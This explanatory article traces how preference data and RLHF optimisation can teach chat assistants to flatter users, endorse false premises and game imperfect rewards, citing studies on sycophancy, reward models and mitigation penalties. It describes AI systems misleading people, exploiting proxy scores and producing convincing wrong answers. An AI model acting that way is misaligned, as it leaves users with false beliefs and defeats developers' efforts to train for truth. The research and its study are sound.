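# How AI training can teach models to mislead users, and why the cause is hard to trace

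## How a chat assistant is trained, and what counts as misleading

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that compute how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, first on an enormous body of writing and then on examples and judgements of good answers. The resulting assistant usually helps users, but it sometimes misleads them by going along with a mistake or arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. "Misleading" here means leaving the user with a false belief, and implies nothing about what the model intends. In the cases of interest, no developer wrote an instruction to mislead anyone, but researchers have measured the behaviour after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard procedure in which people's judgements of answers become a reward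 and the model is trained to increase that reward.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a user asks, "Why can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" The question contains a mistake, because the Wall is far too narrow to see from there. The assistant could say so (the correction), or it could answer that the Wall's great length makes it stand out against the landscape (the endorsement).

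### From predicting text to answering questions

Pre-training comes first. It takes in documents and produces a base model, which can continue any text. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe it, the documents arrive as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model, whose weights start out random, assigns a probability to each token given all the tokens before it. The weights then shift so as to reduce the average of

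−log π(next token | tokens so far),

where π stands for the model's probabilities. This quantity shrinks as the probability of the token that really came next grows. Llama 3, a model from Meta, went through more than 15 trillion tokens in this way. The calculation gives a page that repeats the Great Wall story the same standing as a page that debunks it.

A base model continues the text it is given and does not yet behave like an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how one continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to Florida's governor, a gambling law and a note on the 2009 calendar. Given the Great Wall question, such a model might answer it or write more quiz questions.

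Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, so that it replies to what the user asked. The model still learns by predicting the next token, now in the demonstration answers. People write some of these answers and existing models write others, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The model now gives the Great Wall question a proper reply, but it samples that reply from a probability distribution, so some replies will correct the false claim and others will endorse it. Researchers call the model, viewed as this distribution over answers, a policy.

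The developer next collects preference data by showing labellers prompts, each with two or more candidate answers, and recording which answer they prefer. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who owes a professor an assignment. The labeller prefers a draft email with a polite apology and a new deadline to advice to say you were busy, and few people would disagree. With the Great Wall pair, a labeller who grew up with the story may well pick the answer that endorses it. The record will look exactly like one that an astronomer made, because in its basic form it contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, without the reason for the choice.

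### From preferences to a reward

Nobody can ask a person about every answer that a training run generates, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on the preference records. It takes in a prompt x and an answer y and produces a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

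The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of how the labeller chooses. The labeller perceives each answer's reward plus some random noise, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), this model gives the sigmoid. Scholars first used models of this kind to study how people tell sensations apart and how they choose transport in cities.

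Training then adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 labellers in 100 preferred the endorsement, a reward model that fits them well will score it about one point above the correction. The fitting uses only the labellers' choices and doesn't check either answer against the facts of astronomy. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged, and no particular score separates true answers from false ones.

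Policy optimisation takes in the SFT model, the reward model and a fresh set of prompts, and produces the finished policy. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

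where the answers y come from the policy π, and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero while the policy matches the starting model, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have given. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty cheap and lets the policy chase the score. (Zeng and colleagues put β in front of the penalty, so that in their formulas a larger value means less pressure.)

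The penalty is included because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy optimized too strongly for it drifts away from what people wanted. But the penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model, which is not a reliable source of facts about the Moon. If the endorsement scores a point higher than the correction, moving probability from the correction to the endorsement raises the first term, and the penalty limits the size of that move regardless of which answer is true.

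Developers vary this recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference records, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one, compared with their relative probabilities under the starting model. Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as a program's unit tests or a proof checker, which suit code and mathematics better than marriage advice. Current models often go through several such stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model with 16 billion parameters (another word for weights). The model comes with saved copies from pre-training, mid-training, long-context extension, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so anyone with the hardware could put the Great Wall question to each copy.

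Commercial developers also mix several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published guidelines and whether users like the answer, and says that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. A model may well be rewarded for correctness, then, but the effect depends on how much that reward counts relative to the others.

Users interact with the trained model through a harness, the software around the model. The harness combines the user's message with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and passes the text to the model. It may also add notes from earlier conversations and results from tools such as web search. A search result about the Great Wall myth can lead the model to correct the myth instead of endorsing it, even though the weights haven't changed. Developers can also change the harness quickly. When OpenAI found in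 April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering, it changed the system prompt late that Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

### Correct, convincing and high-scoring

What the developer wants from all this is a correct answer to the question. What training supplies is a number that descends, at some distance, from people's opinions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities here:

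- **Correctness** (they write R*) is what the developer is really after. Establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit, often several to an item, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- **The human verdict** (R^human) is what an individual evaluator decides in practice, usually against the clock. Evaluators overlook subtle errors, and they approve some flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
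- **The training score** (R^train) is an automatic stand-in for the human verdict, such as the output of a reward model.

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how much a training reward can differ from correctness, even when everyone involved does a sensible job. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, 34 on average. Student evaluators had ten minutes to reach a verdict. Because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. This two-test score correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, not far below the agreement between one human and another (0.63), while actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. The two-test score was therefore the better model of the evaluators, but a program could earn the reward and still fail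 the remaining tests.

A wrong answer can earn reward through any such flaw, but it does not always mislead people. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarisation system that exploited ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, and produced summaries that scored well but were barely readable. A human reader would not have been fooled by them, but the harm arises when human judgment fails too. If labellers like the endorsement, the reward model learns to score it highly, and the answer that earns the reward also convinces the user.

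The gap can lead training to reward misleading answers, but it doesn't make them inevitable. The model has to produce such answers during training, and they have to score higher than the alternatives. If the model can produce a correct answer that scores higher still, the same optimisation favours the correct answer.

### Kinds of misleading answer

Readers can rarely tell from a misleading answer's text how it came about. "The Wall is so long that it shows up from the Moon" could be a mistake, flattery, mere plausible talk or a lie. These differ in what the answer depends on. For some of them, it matters whether the model represents the truth internally, meaning that some state inside the network varies with whether a claim is true and the rest of the computation can use that state.

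| Kind | In the Great Wall case | Must the model represent the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The model's best estimate is that the Wall is visible, and the answer follows that estimate | No |
| Sycophancy | The answer says the Wall is visible because the user assumed so | No |
| Indifference to truth | The answer sounds right, and whether the Wall is visible has no influence on it | No |
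| True statements chosen to mislead | "Astronauts have photographed the Wall from space", which is true of low orbit | Yes, and also what the user will conclude |
| Lying | The answer says the Wall is visible although the model represents that claim as false | Yes, or what the model takes for the truth |

Sycophancy is the easiest of these to identify from outside. Shapira and colleagues take prompts that state or imply a false belief, and define a policy's sycophancy as the average degree to which its answers endorse that belief. They measure agreement without accounting for accuracy; the belief is false because of how they choose the prompts. They exclude mistakes caused by a lack of competence, which occur even when the user has signalled no opinion. This suggests a simple check. If a model agrees with a user who assumes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it can be asked neutrally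 whether that is true. Ignorance is enough to explain the endorsement if the model gets the neutral question wrong too, but if it answers correctly, the user's assumption made the difference.

That pattern alone doesn't show that the model lied. A model that had only learned to continue in the direction the user was already going would produce it, without needing any stored fact about the Wall. So would a model that computes the right answer and then overrides it. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence about what happens inside the network, or at least about how the model behaves across many variations of the question.

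The photograph answer raises a similar difficulty. If raters happen to reward accurate remarks that leave a flattering impression, training can make those remarks common even if the model represents nothing about what the user will infer. The user ends up just as wrong, although neither the model nor any person selected the remark to mislead.

### A written rule for comparison

Some machines mislead because people designed them to. In the statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its employees had designed software to defeat American emissions tests on diesel cars. The software recognised the standard driving patterns used in laboratory tests and ran the car in a mode that met the limits for nitrogen oxides. Otherwise it switched to a mode in which emissions sometimes reached 35 times the standard. According to the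 statement, a supervisor was briefed on the function at a meeting in about November 2006, decided to go ahead with it, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In about April 2013 another supervisor authorised an addition that used the angle of the steering wheel to help detect tests, because the wheel isn't turned when a car is on a test stand.

The routine was in the engine controller's firmware, where outsiders found it. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, traced it to a block of logic with the innocuous name "customer-specific acoustic condition". The variable stNsCharCor was 1 in testing mode and 0 in normal driving. The researchers also reconstructed the steering-wheel check as a few lines of code. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the software ruled out a test. They found strong evidence that Bosch, the controller's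 supplier, had created the device and that Volkswagen had enabled it. The device was hard to discover; the first cars with the software were of model year 2009, and the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency issued its notice of violation in September 2015. But it was a specific condition in the code, with a name and a threshold, and people had decided to put it there.

An assistant can learn to endorse the Great Wall story through a series of small training steps. A labeller prefers the friendlier of two answers, a reward model is trained on that choice and many others, and an algorithm then makes similar answers slightly more probable. The assistant's weights contain no readable rule for agreeing with the user, and the developers may never have approved one.

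## What preference data reward besides truth

A labeller who picks one of two answers reacts to everything that differs between them. One answer may be more accurate, but it may also be longer, more confident, warmer, better laid out or closer to what the user already believed. The data record only the choice, so the reward model has to learn from many choices which features make people pick an answer.

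A simplified reward shows what can go wrong. Suppose each feature of an answer adds some number of points:

r = a · (correct) + b · (agrees with the user) + c · (confident) + d · (long)

Training sets a, b, c and d to the values that best predict the recorded choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that correctness adds 1 point, agreement 0.6, and confidence and length 0.3 each. A short, hedged correction of the Great Wall story then scores 1. A long, confident endorsement scores 1.2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 55% chance of being chosen over the correction, even though correctness has the largest weight. A real reward model is a neural network with no such list of weights, but anything in an answer that helps predict the choice can raise its score.

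A feature of an answer can predict which answers labellers choose even if no labeller cares about it. Long answers may win because they cover more of what the user asked, and a reward model that learns to favour length will then reward padding too. The same can happen with headings and bullet points. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers, the answers usually come from two different models. If the better model also tends to write longer answers, length will predict the votes even if voters ignore it.

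Confident wording is some evidence of accuracy, because people who know an answer have less reason to hedge. A labeller in a hurry can therefore reasonably use it to judge answers. But a model can learn to drop its hedges without learning more about the subject.

### Evidence that people prefer agreement

The usual source for the claim that preference data cause sycophancy is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an Anthropic paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) summarise its method in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Sharma and colleagues first found sycophancy in five assistants, which matched users' views, gave way to users on factual matters and repeated their errors. They then labelled the linguistic features of answers in HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers. They used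 a Bayesian regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the others stay fixed. Answers that matched the user's beliefs tended to be chosen. They concluded that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Preference data may be only part of the cause. Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence on RLHF and sycophancy as mostly observational. It often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or some interaction of the two produced the increase in sycophancy. The effect in the data may also be small. In a later study of four preference datasets, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues also summarise, preferred answers flattered the user's self-image only slightly more often than rejected ones.

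Randomised experiments can show whether agreement itself makes people rate an answer more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments about quarrels between people, with 2,405 American participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either affirming or critical.

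Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the experiment that varied the tone of replies about imagined disputes, and in the live chats about real conflicts, they trusted the affirming model more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. Affirmation also made participants less willing to apologise or make amends and more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes.

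In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues separated affirmation from warmth by writing each reply in two styles, one friendly and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so participants liked being told that they had acted well, regardless of style. Warmth may still matter when models are trained for it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, showed that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

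Participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A labeller who similarly mistakes flattery for a fair verdict has no reason to mark it down when providing preference data.

These experiments do not show how a model comes to flatter. Each participant rated one kind of reply, whereas a labeller would choose between two. The experiments had no neutral condition, so the ratings might partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 current models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They think optimising for immediate user satisfaction has probably already made models more affirming, but they did not train a model to test this.

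### How often the more agreeable answer wins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, looked for the preference in the training records. They point out that counting agreement is not enough, because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. So they built an automatic grader, a language model with detailed instructions, that judges both the user's claim and the answer.

The grader gives each claim one of seven labels, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. One example of an invalid claim is that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The grader then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. A separate yes-or-no flag marks inappropriate agreement, where the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On 299 test items, the grader's flag matched the majority of three human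 judges 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so it is somewhat too strict.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets and kept the 41,783 examples in which the user made at least one claim. Of these, 18,060 came from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose the best of four answers. They split these four-way choices into pairs. For every pair in the three datasets, they checked whether the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, less agreeable or equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, it was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

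Ties were the most common result in each dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a little over 52% in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points. This advantage is real but modest, and an answer that was clearly better in another way could easily overcome it.

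The overall gap includes both cases where agreement was right and cases where it was wrong. The next table separates some of them and gives each gap in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
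| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with people who are right. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim is invalid, the gap shrinks to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and turns slightly negative in Community Alignment. But in Chatbot Arena it grows to 23.4 points, the largest figure in the table and the best support here for the original explanation.

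The stricter yes-or-no flag shows a weaker preference for inappropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. HH-RLHF shows a similar difference, and Community Alignment almost none. People also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged them. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer did this in 6.3% of pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%. This is a useful training signal, because an assistant that contradicts everyone would also misinform people.

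Two other language models regraded the data as a check, and both found a positive overall gap in all three datasets, but the graders often disagreed about individual answers. On the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena answers that all three had graded, the main grader flagged inappropriate agreement in 42% and one of the others in 31%. The individual cells of the table are less reliable than the totals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any cell with more than 100 comparisons, and in a cell of about that size chance alone can move the gap by several points. They also label each example by its least valid claim and by every kind of content in it, so a conversation that contains a false fact and an unrelated moral judgement may count as "invalid, moral or interpersonal".

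Three of the paper's authors helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. Not all of its results are good, though. Among its American annotators, the gap for invalid factual claims like the Great Wall story was +10.1 points, based on 375 comparisons.

### How sound judgements can teach a model to agree

A model could learn to endorse false claims even from labellers who never made a mistake. Suppose each of 100 prompts contains a claim by the user, and 80 of the claims are true and 20 are false. For each prompt, the labeller sees one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and always picks the correct one, so the agreeing answer wins 80 times.

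Suppose the reward model can detect agreement but cannot distinguish users' true claims from their false ones. It then fits the data best by giving agreement the same lead on every prompt, including the Great Wall one. The lead that produces an 80% chance of winning is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4 points. The reward model has therefore learned to reward agreement, even though the labellers rewarded accuracy every time.

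The outcome depends on whether the reward model can identify the Great Wall story as false. If it can, it can fit all 100 choices by rewarding agreement with true claims and correction of false ones, and the unwanted lead disappears. The problem should therefore be worst on obscure questions, where the reward model is least able to identify false claims and the user probably most needs the correction.

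The mixture of prompts also matters. With 50 true claims and 50 false ones, agreement would win half the time and have no lead, even if the reward model chose at random. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend that developers check how valid claims are distributed in a preference dataset and reweight the examples before training, so that agreement is not rewarded where users need correcting. They raise the possibility that a model may generalise from agreeing with valid claims to agreeing in general, but they audited the labels without training a model on them, so their study does not show whether this happens or how strongly.

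### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users who judge answers to their own questions. This may explain the 23.4-point gap there, if the bias towards agreement is strongest when people judge answers to prompts they wrote.

There are two reasons to expect people to reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. Someone who asks why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon already believes that it is, so an answer that agrees will look correct to them, while a labeller drawn at random may know better. The person asking also has more pride at stake than a stranger does, particularly if the question is whether they treated a friend badly.

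Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest something close to this. They write that Chatbot Arena voters may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment's setting may encourage annotators to think more explicitly about values. HH-RLHF falls in between, because its crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the three gaps are in the order the conjecture predicts: +23.4 points for Chatbot Arena, +3.4 for HH-RLHF and −2.3 for Community Alignment.

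Other results from the same study fit less well. HH-RLHF has a larger overall gap than Chatbot Arena. And when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but signalled that they were open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points, meaning the preferred answers were on balance less agreeable. Such users apparently reward an assistant for telling them they are wrong. Differences in what users want may explain part of the difference between datasets, since Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who signal that they want validation.

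In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation raised quality ratings on a seven-point scale by 0.46 points when participants discussed their own conflicts, and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined someone else's. If a personal stake strengthened the preference for affirmation, the first number should have been the largest. But the comparison is rough, because a live conversation differs from a single written reply in many ways, and even the participants with imagined disputes were asked to take the user's side.

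Neither study tests the conjecture. The three datasets differ in their users, their topics, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions to the judges, and any of these could explain the gaps. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions, to the person who wrote each prompt and to a stranger. If prompt writers preferred answers that endorse a false claim more often than strangers did, the difference would measure the effect of having written the prompt.

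### When an AI does the judging

Developers also use language models as judges, because they are cheaper than people and can score every answer during training. Such a judge works from a rubric, a written description of a good answer. The trouble with human preferences can remain, because somebody has to decide what goes in the rubric, and it is easy to describe a virtue like supportiveness in a way that rules out disagreeing with the user.

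Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values they chose because each seemed likely to favour sycophancy. They started from about 3,600 values other researchers had observed in real conversations with an AI. A language model rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. The model then took the 200 highest-rated values and predicted, in 20 test scenarios, which of two answers a judge devoted to each value would prefer. The final list included empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony.

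Another model, Claude Opus, wrote the rubrics. The instructions it was given didn't mention sycophancy, but several of its rubrics nearly required it. The supportiveness rubric rewards answers that validate the user's views and penalises those that challenge the user's position. The social harmony rubric favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric. The opposite rubric for social harmony rewards factual corrections even if they cause friction.

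The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, under each of the 40 rubrics. The model wrote eight answers to every prompt, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 5. Training made answers more probable if they scored above the average for their prompt and made the others less probable. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each copy on 3,328 messages written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a doubtful claim.

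Copies trained on the rubrics that stressed a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for copies trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was higher with the rubrics that stressed the value for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The average difference rose from 0.34 points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end, when it was still growing.

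The result is hard to attribute to luck because it was consistent across values, but the effect is small given how openly the rubrics favoured agreement. A copy trained with a neutral judge already agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. The agreeable rubrics raised that rate by only 2 points, and the rest of the gap came from the opposite rubrics lowering it. The same researchers measured a larger increase, about 7 points across 14 models, just by placing a description of the user before the question.

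They also repeated the training with 20 values drawn at random, which had mixed effects. Stressing self-expression or awareness of context raised inappropriate agreement, while stressing clinical precision or realistic expectations lowered it. The rubric for clinical precision penalises answers that replace accuracy with reassuring generalities. The results for the selected values therefore show that a kindly worded rubric can teach a model to agree too readily, but not how often developers' own rubrics do so. The experiments used one small model, and the effect might be weaker in larger models or with other training methods.

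## How optimisation turns a small bias into a large one

Preference data show only a mild bias towards agreement. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, judges preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of untied pairs. A policy trained on such data can still agree far more often than that, because training keeps making high-scoring answers more probable even after the policy has matched the judges' preferences. Shapira and colleagues show how the size of the change depends on the reward, the optimisation pressure β and the answers the starting model already gives.

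### How training reweights answers

The training objective rewards a high average score and penalises divergence from the starting model π₀. If the policy could become any distribution over answers at all, the best one for a given prompt would be

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take logarithms, solve for r and put the result into the objective. The objective for any policy π then becomes

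(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. An answer that the starting model would never give still has zero probability after training.

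Invented numbers for the Great Wall question illustrate the effect. Suppose judges prefer the endorsement to the correction 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Suppose also that all endorsements get one score and all corrections another, and that the starting model endorses the story 30% of the time. Its odds of endorsing are 0.3 to 0.7, and training multiplies those odds by 1.5^β.

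| Optimisation pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Policy endorses the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 4 | 5.06 | 68% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 92% |

In every row, the judges chose the correction two times in five, but at β = 8 the policy gives it only about one time in twelve.

The starting model matters too. If it endorsed the story only 1% of the time, optimisation would raise that to 1.5% at β = 1 and about 5% at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. But this protection weakens as optimisation pressure increases, and at β = 8 the model that started at 1% would endorse the story 21% of the time.

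### When a behaviour grows

Real endorsements don't all get the same score, and neither do real corrections. To handle this, let g(y) measure some behaviour in an answer, such as 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the trained policy, the average of g is the starting model's average of g · e^(β·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g gives

change in g = Cov₀(g, e^(β·r)) / Z,

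where Cov₀ is the covariance over the starting model's answers. Since Z is positive, the behaviour grows exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential weight. The formula works for any bounded measure, including length or the number of apologies, whether or not the judges cared about it.

When the pressure is weak, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the condition becomes simpler. For a yes-or-no behaviour that the starting model shows with probability p, the change is about

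β · p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it).

At β = 0.1, the Great Wall example gives 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.41, an increase of just under one percentage point. The direction of the change depends only on which of the two average rewards is higher, so a developer could predict it by scoring samples of endorsements and corrections.

That gap comes from the comparisons in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices, the gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. It can therefore be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce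 agreement because the judges' strong rejection of a few answers outweighs their slight preference for the rest.

Under strong pressure, the average scores can wrongly predict whether endorsements will become more or less common, because the exponential weight gives so much influence to the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. In a version with invented numbers, every endorsement scores 1, 98% of corrections score 0, and the other 2%, which are exceptionally clear, score 3. Endorsements therefore average 1 and corrections 0.06. The policy initially endorses the story 30% of the time. This rises to 46% at β = 1, but falls to 26% at β = 2 and 5% at β = 3 as the rare, high-scoring corrections gain weight.

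Optimisation can make a rare bad answer common if the reward scores it highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, which the starting model produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The rare answer is the least acceptable, but a spurious component of the reward gives it the highest score. Across the starting model's answers, the reward still correlates with acceptability, so it looks sound until optimisation makes the rare answer more likely. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar problem in a training run. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the model being trained produced more and more of them until training collapsed.

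### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without changing any weights. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, the other N − 1 answers must all score no higher, which has probability U(y)^(N−1). The change in a behaviour is therefore

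N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

This has the same form as the earlier result, but uses a power of the answer's rank instead of the exponential of its score. A larger N puts more weight on the top-ranked answers.

Because only ranks count, even a tiny difference in scores can have a large effect. Suppose every endorsement scored just 0.01 points higher than every correction. Best-of-4 would then return a correction only if all four answers were corrections. If the starting model endorsed the story 30% of the time, best-of-4 would return an endorsement 76% of the time. In practice, the scores of the two groups overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

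### Measurements on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They used factual questions to which the user adds a doubtful opinion. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the assistant's previous answer and asks if it is sure.

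For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not clearly reduce the bias.

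On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the average reward favoured the correction. The theory predicts that optimisation will make a model more sycophantic on prompts where the average reward favours agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. The researchers tested this by applying best-of-N selection to a different model, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, agreement rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second.

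The test is partly circular, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But it sorted the prompts by scoring answers that another model had written under explicit instructions. The result therefore shows that the bias carried over to answers written without instructions to slant them.

A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version. This is a single comparison, and such comparisons are hard to interpret. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which a model changes its answer doesn't separate the influence of the user's claim from how firmly the model held its original answer.

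The 30–40% figure also has weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, and answers written to support the user may also be more assertive or encouraging. At least one question has no factual answer, since it asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue. Companies often use larger, private reward models, for which the figure could be quite different.

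### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer could subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that agrees with false premises no more often than the starting model did, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the ordinary result of training. They prove that there is exactly one, and that it comes from training on the corrected reward

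r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y),

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the false premise and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ equals (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ is the average exponential weight of the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is that of its correcting answers.

In the first Great Wall example, λ is ln(1.5) at every value of β. This penalty cancels the judges' bias, so the policy endorses the story 30% of the time, as the starting model did. The penalty is the same for every endorsement, so training can still favour clear endorsements and corrections over muddled ones. But the penalty only prevents the endorsement rate from rising and doesn't reduce it below 30%.

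Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average across many false-premise prompts. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

The method depends on a reliable way to detect agreement. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier or a linear probe, which reads a property from the model's internal activity. Users often only hint at their views, and an answer can endorse a view through what it mentions, so any detector will make mistakes. Training against the detector may favour endorsements that it misses. The formula also applies only to prompts with false premises, so the developer has to know which premises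 are false. If the penalty applied to every prompt, it would discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

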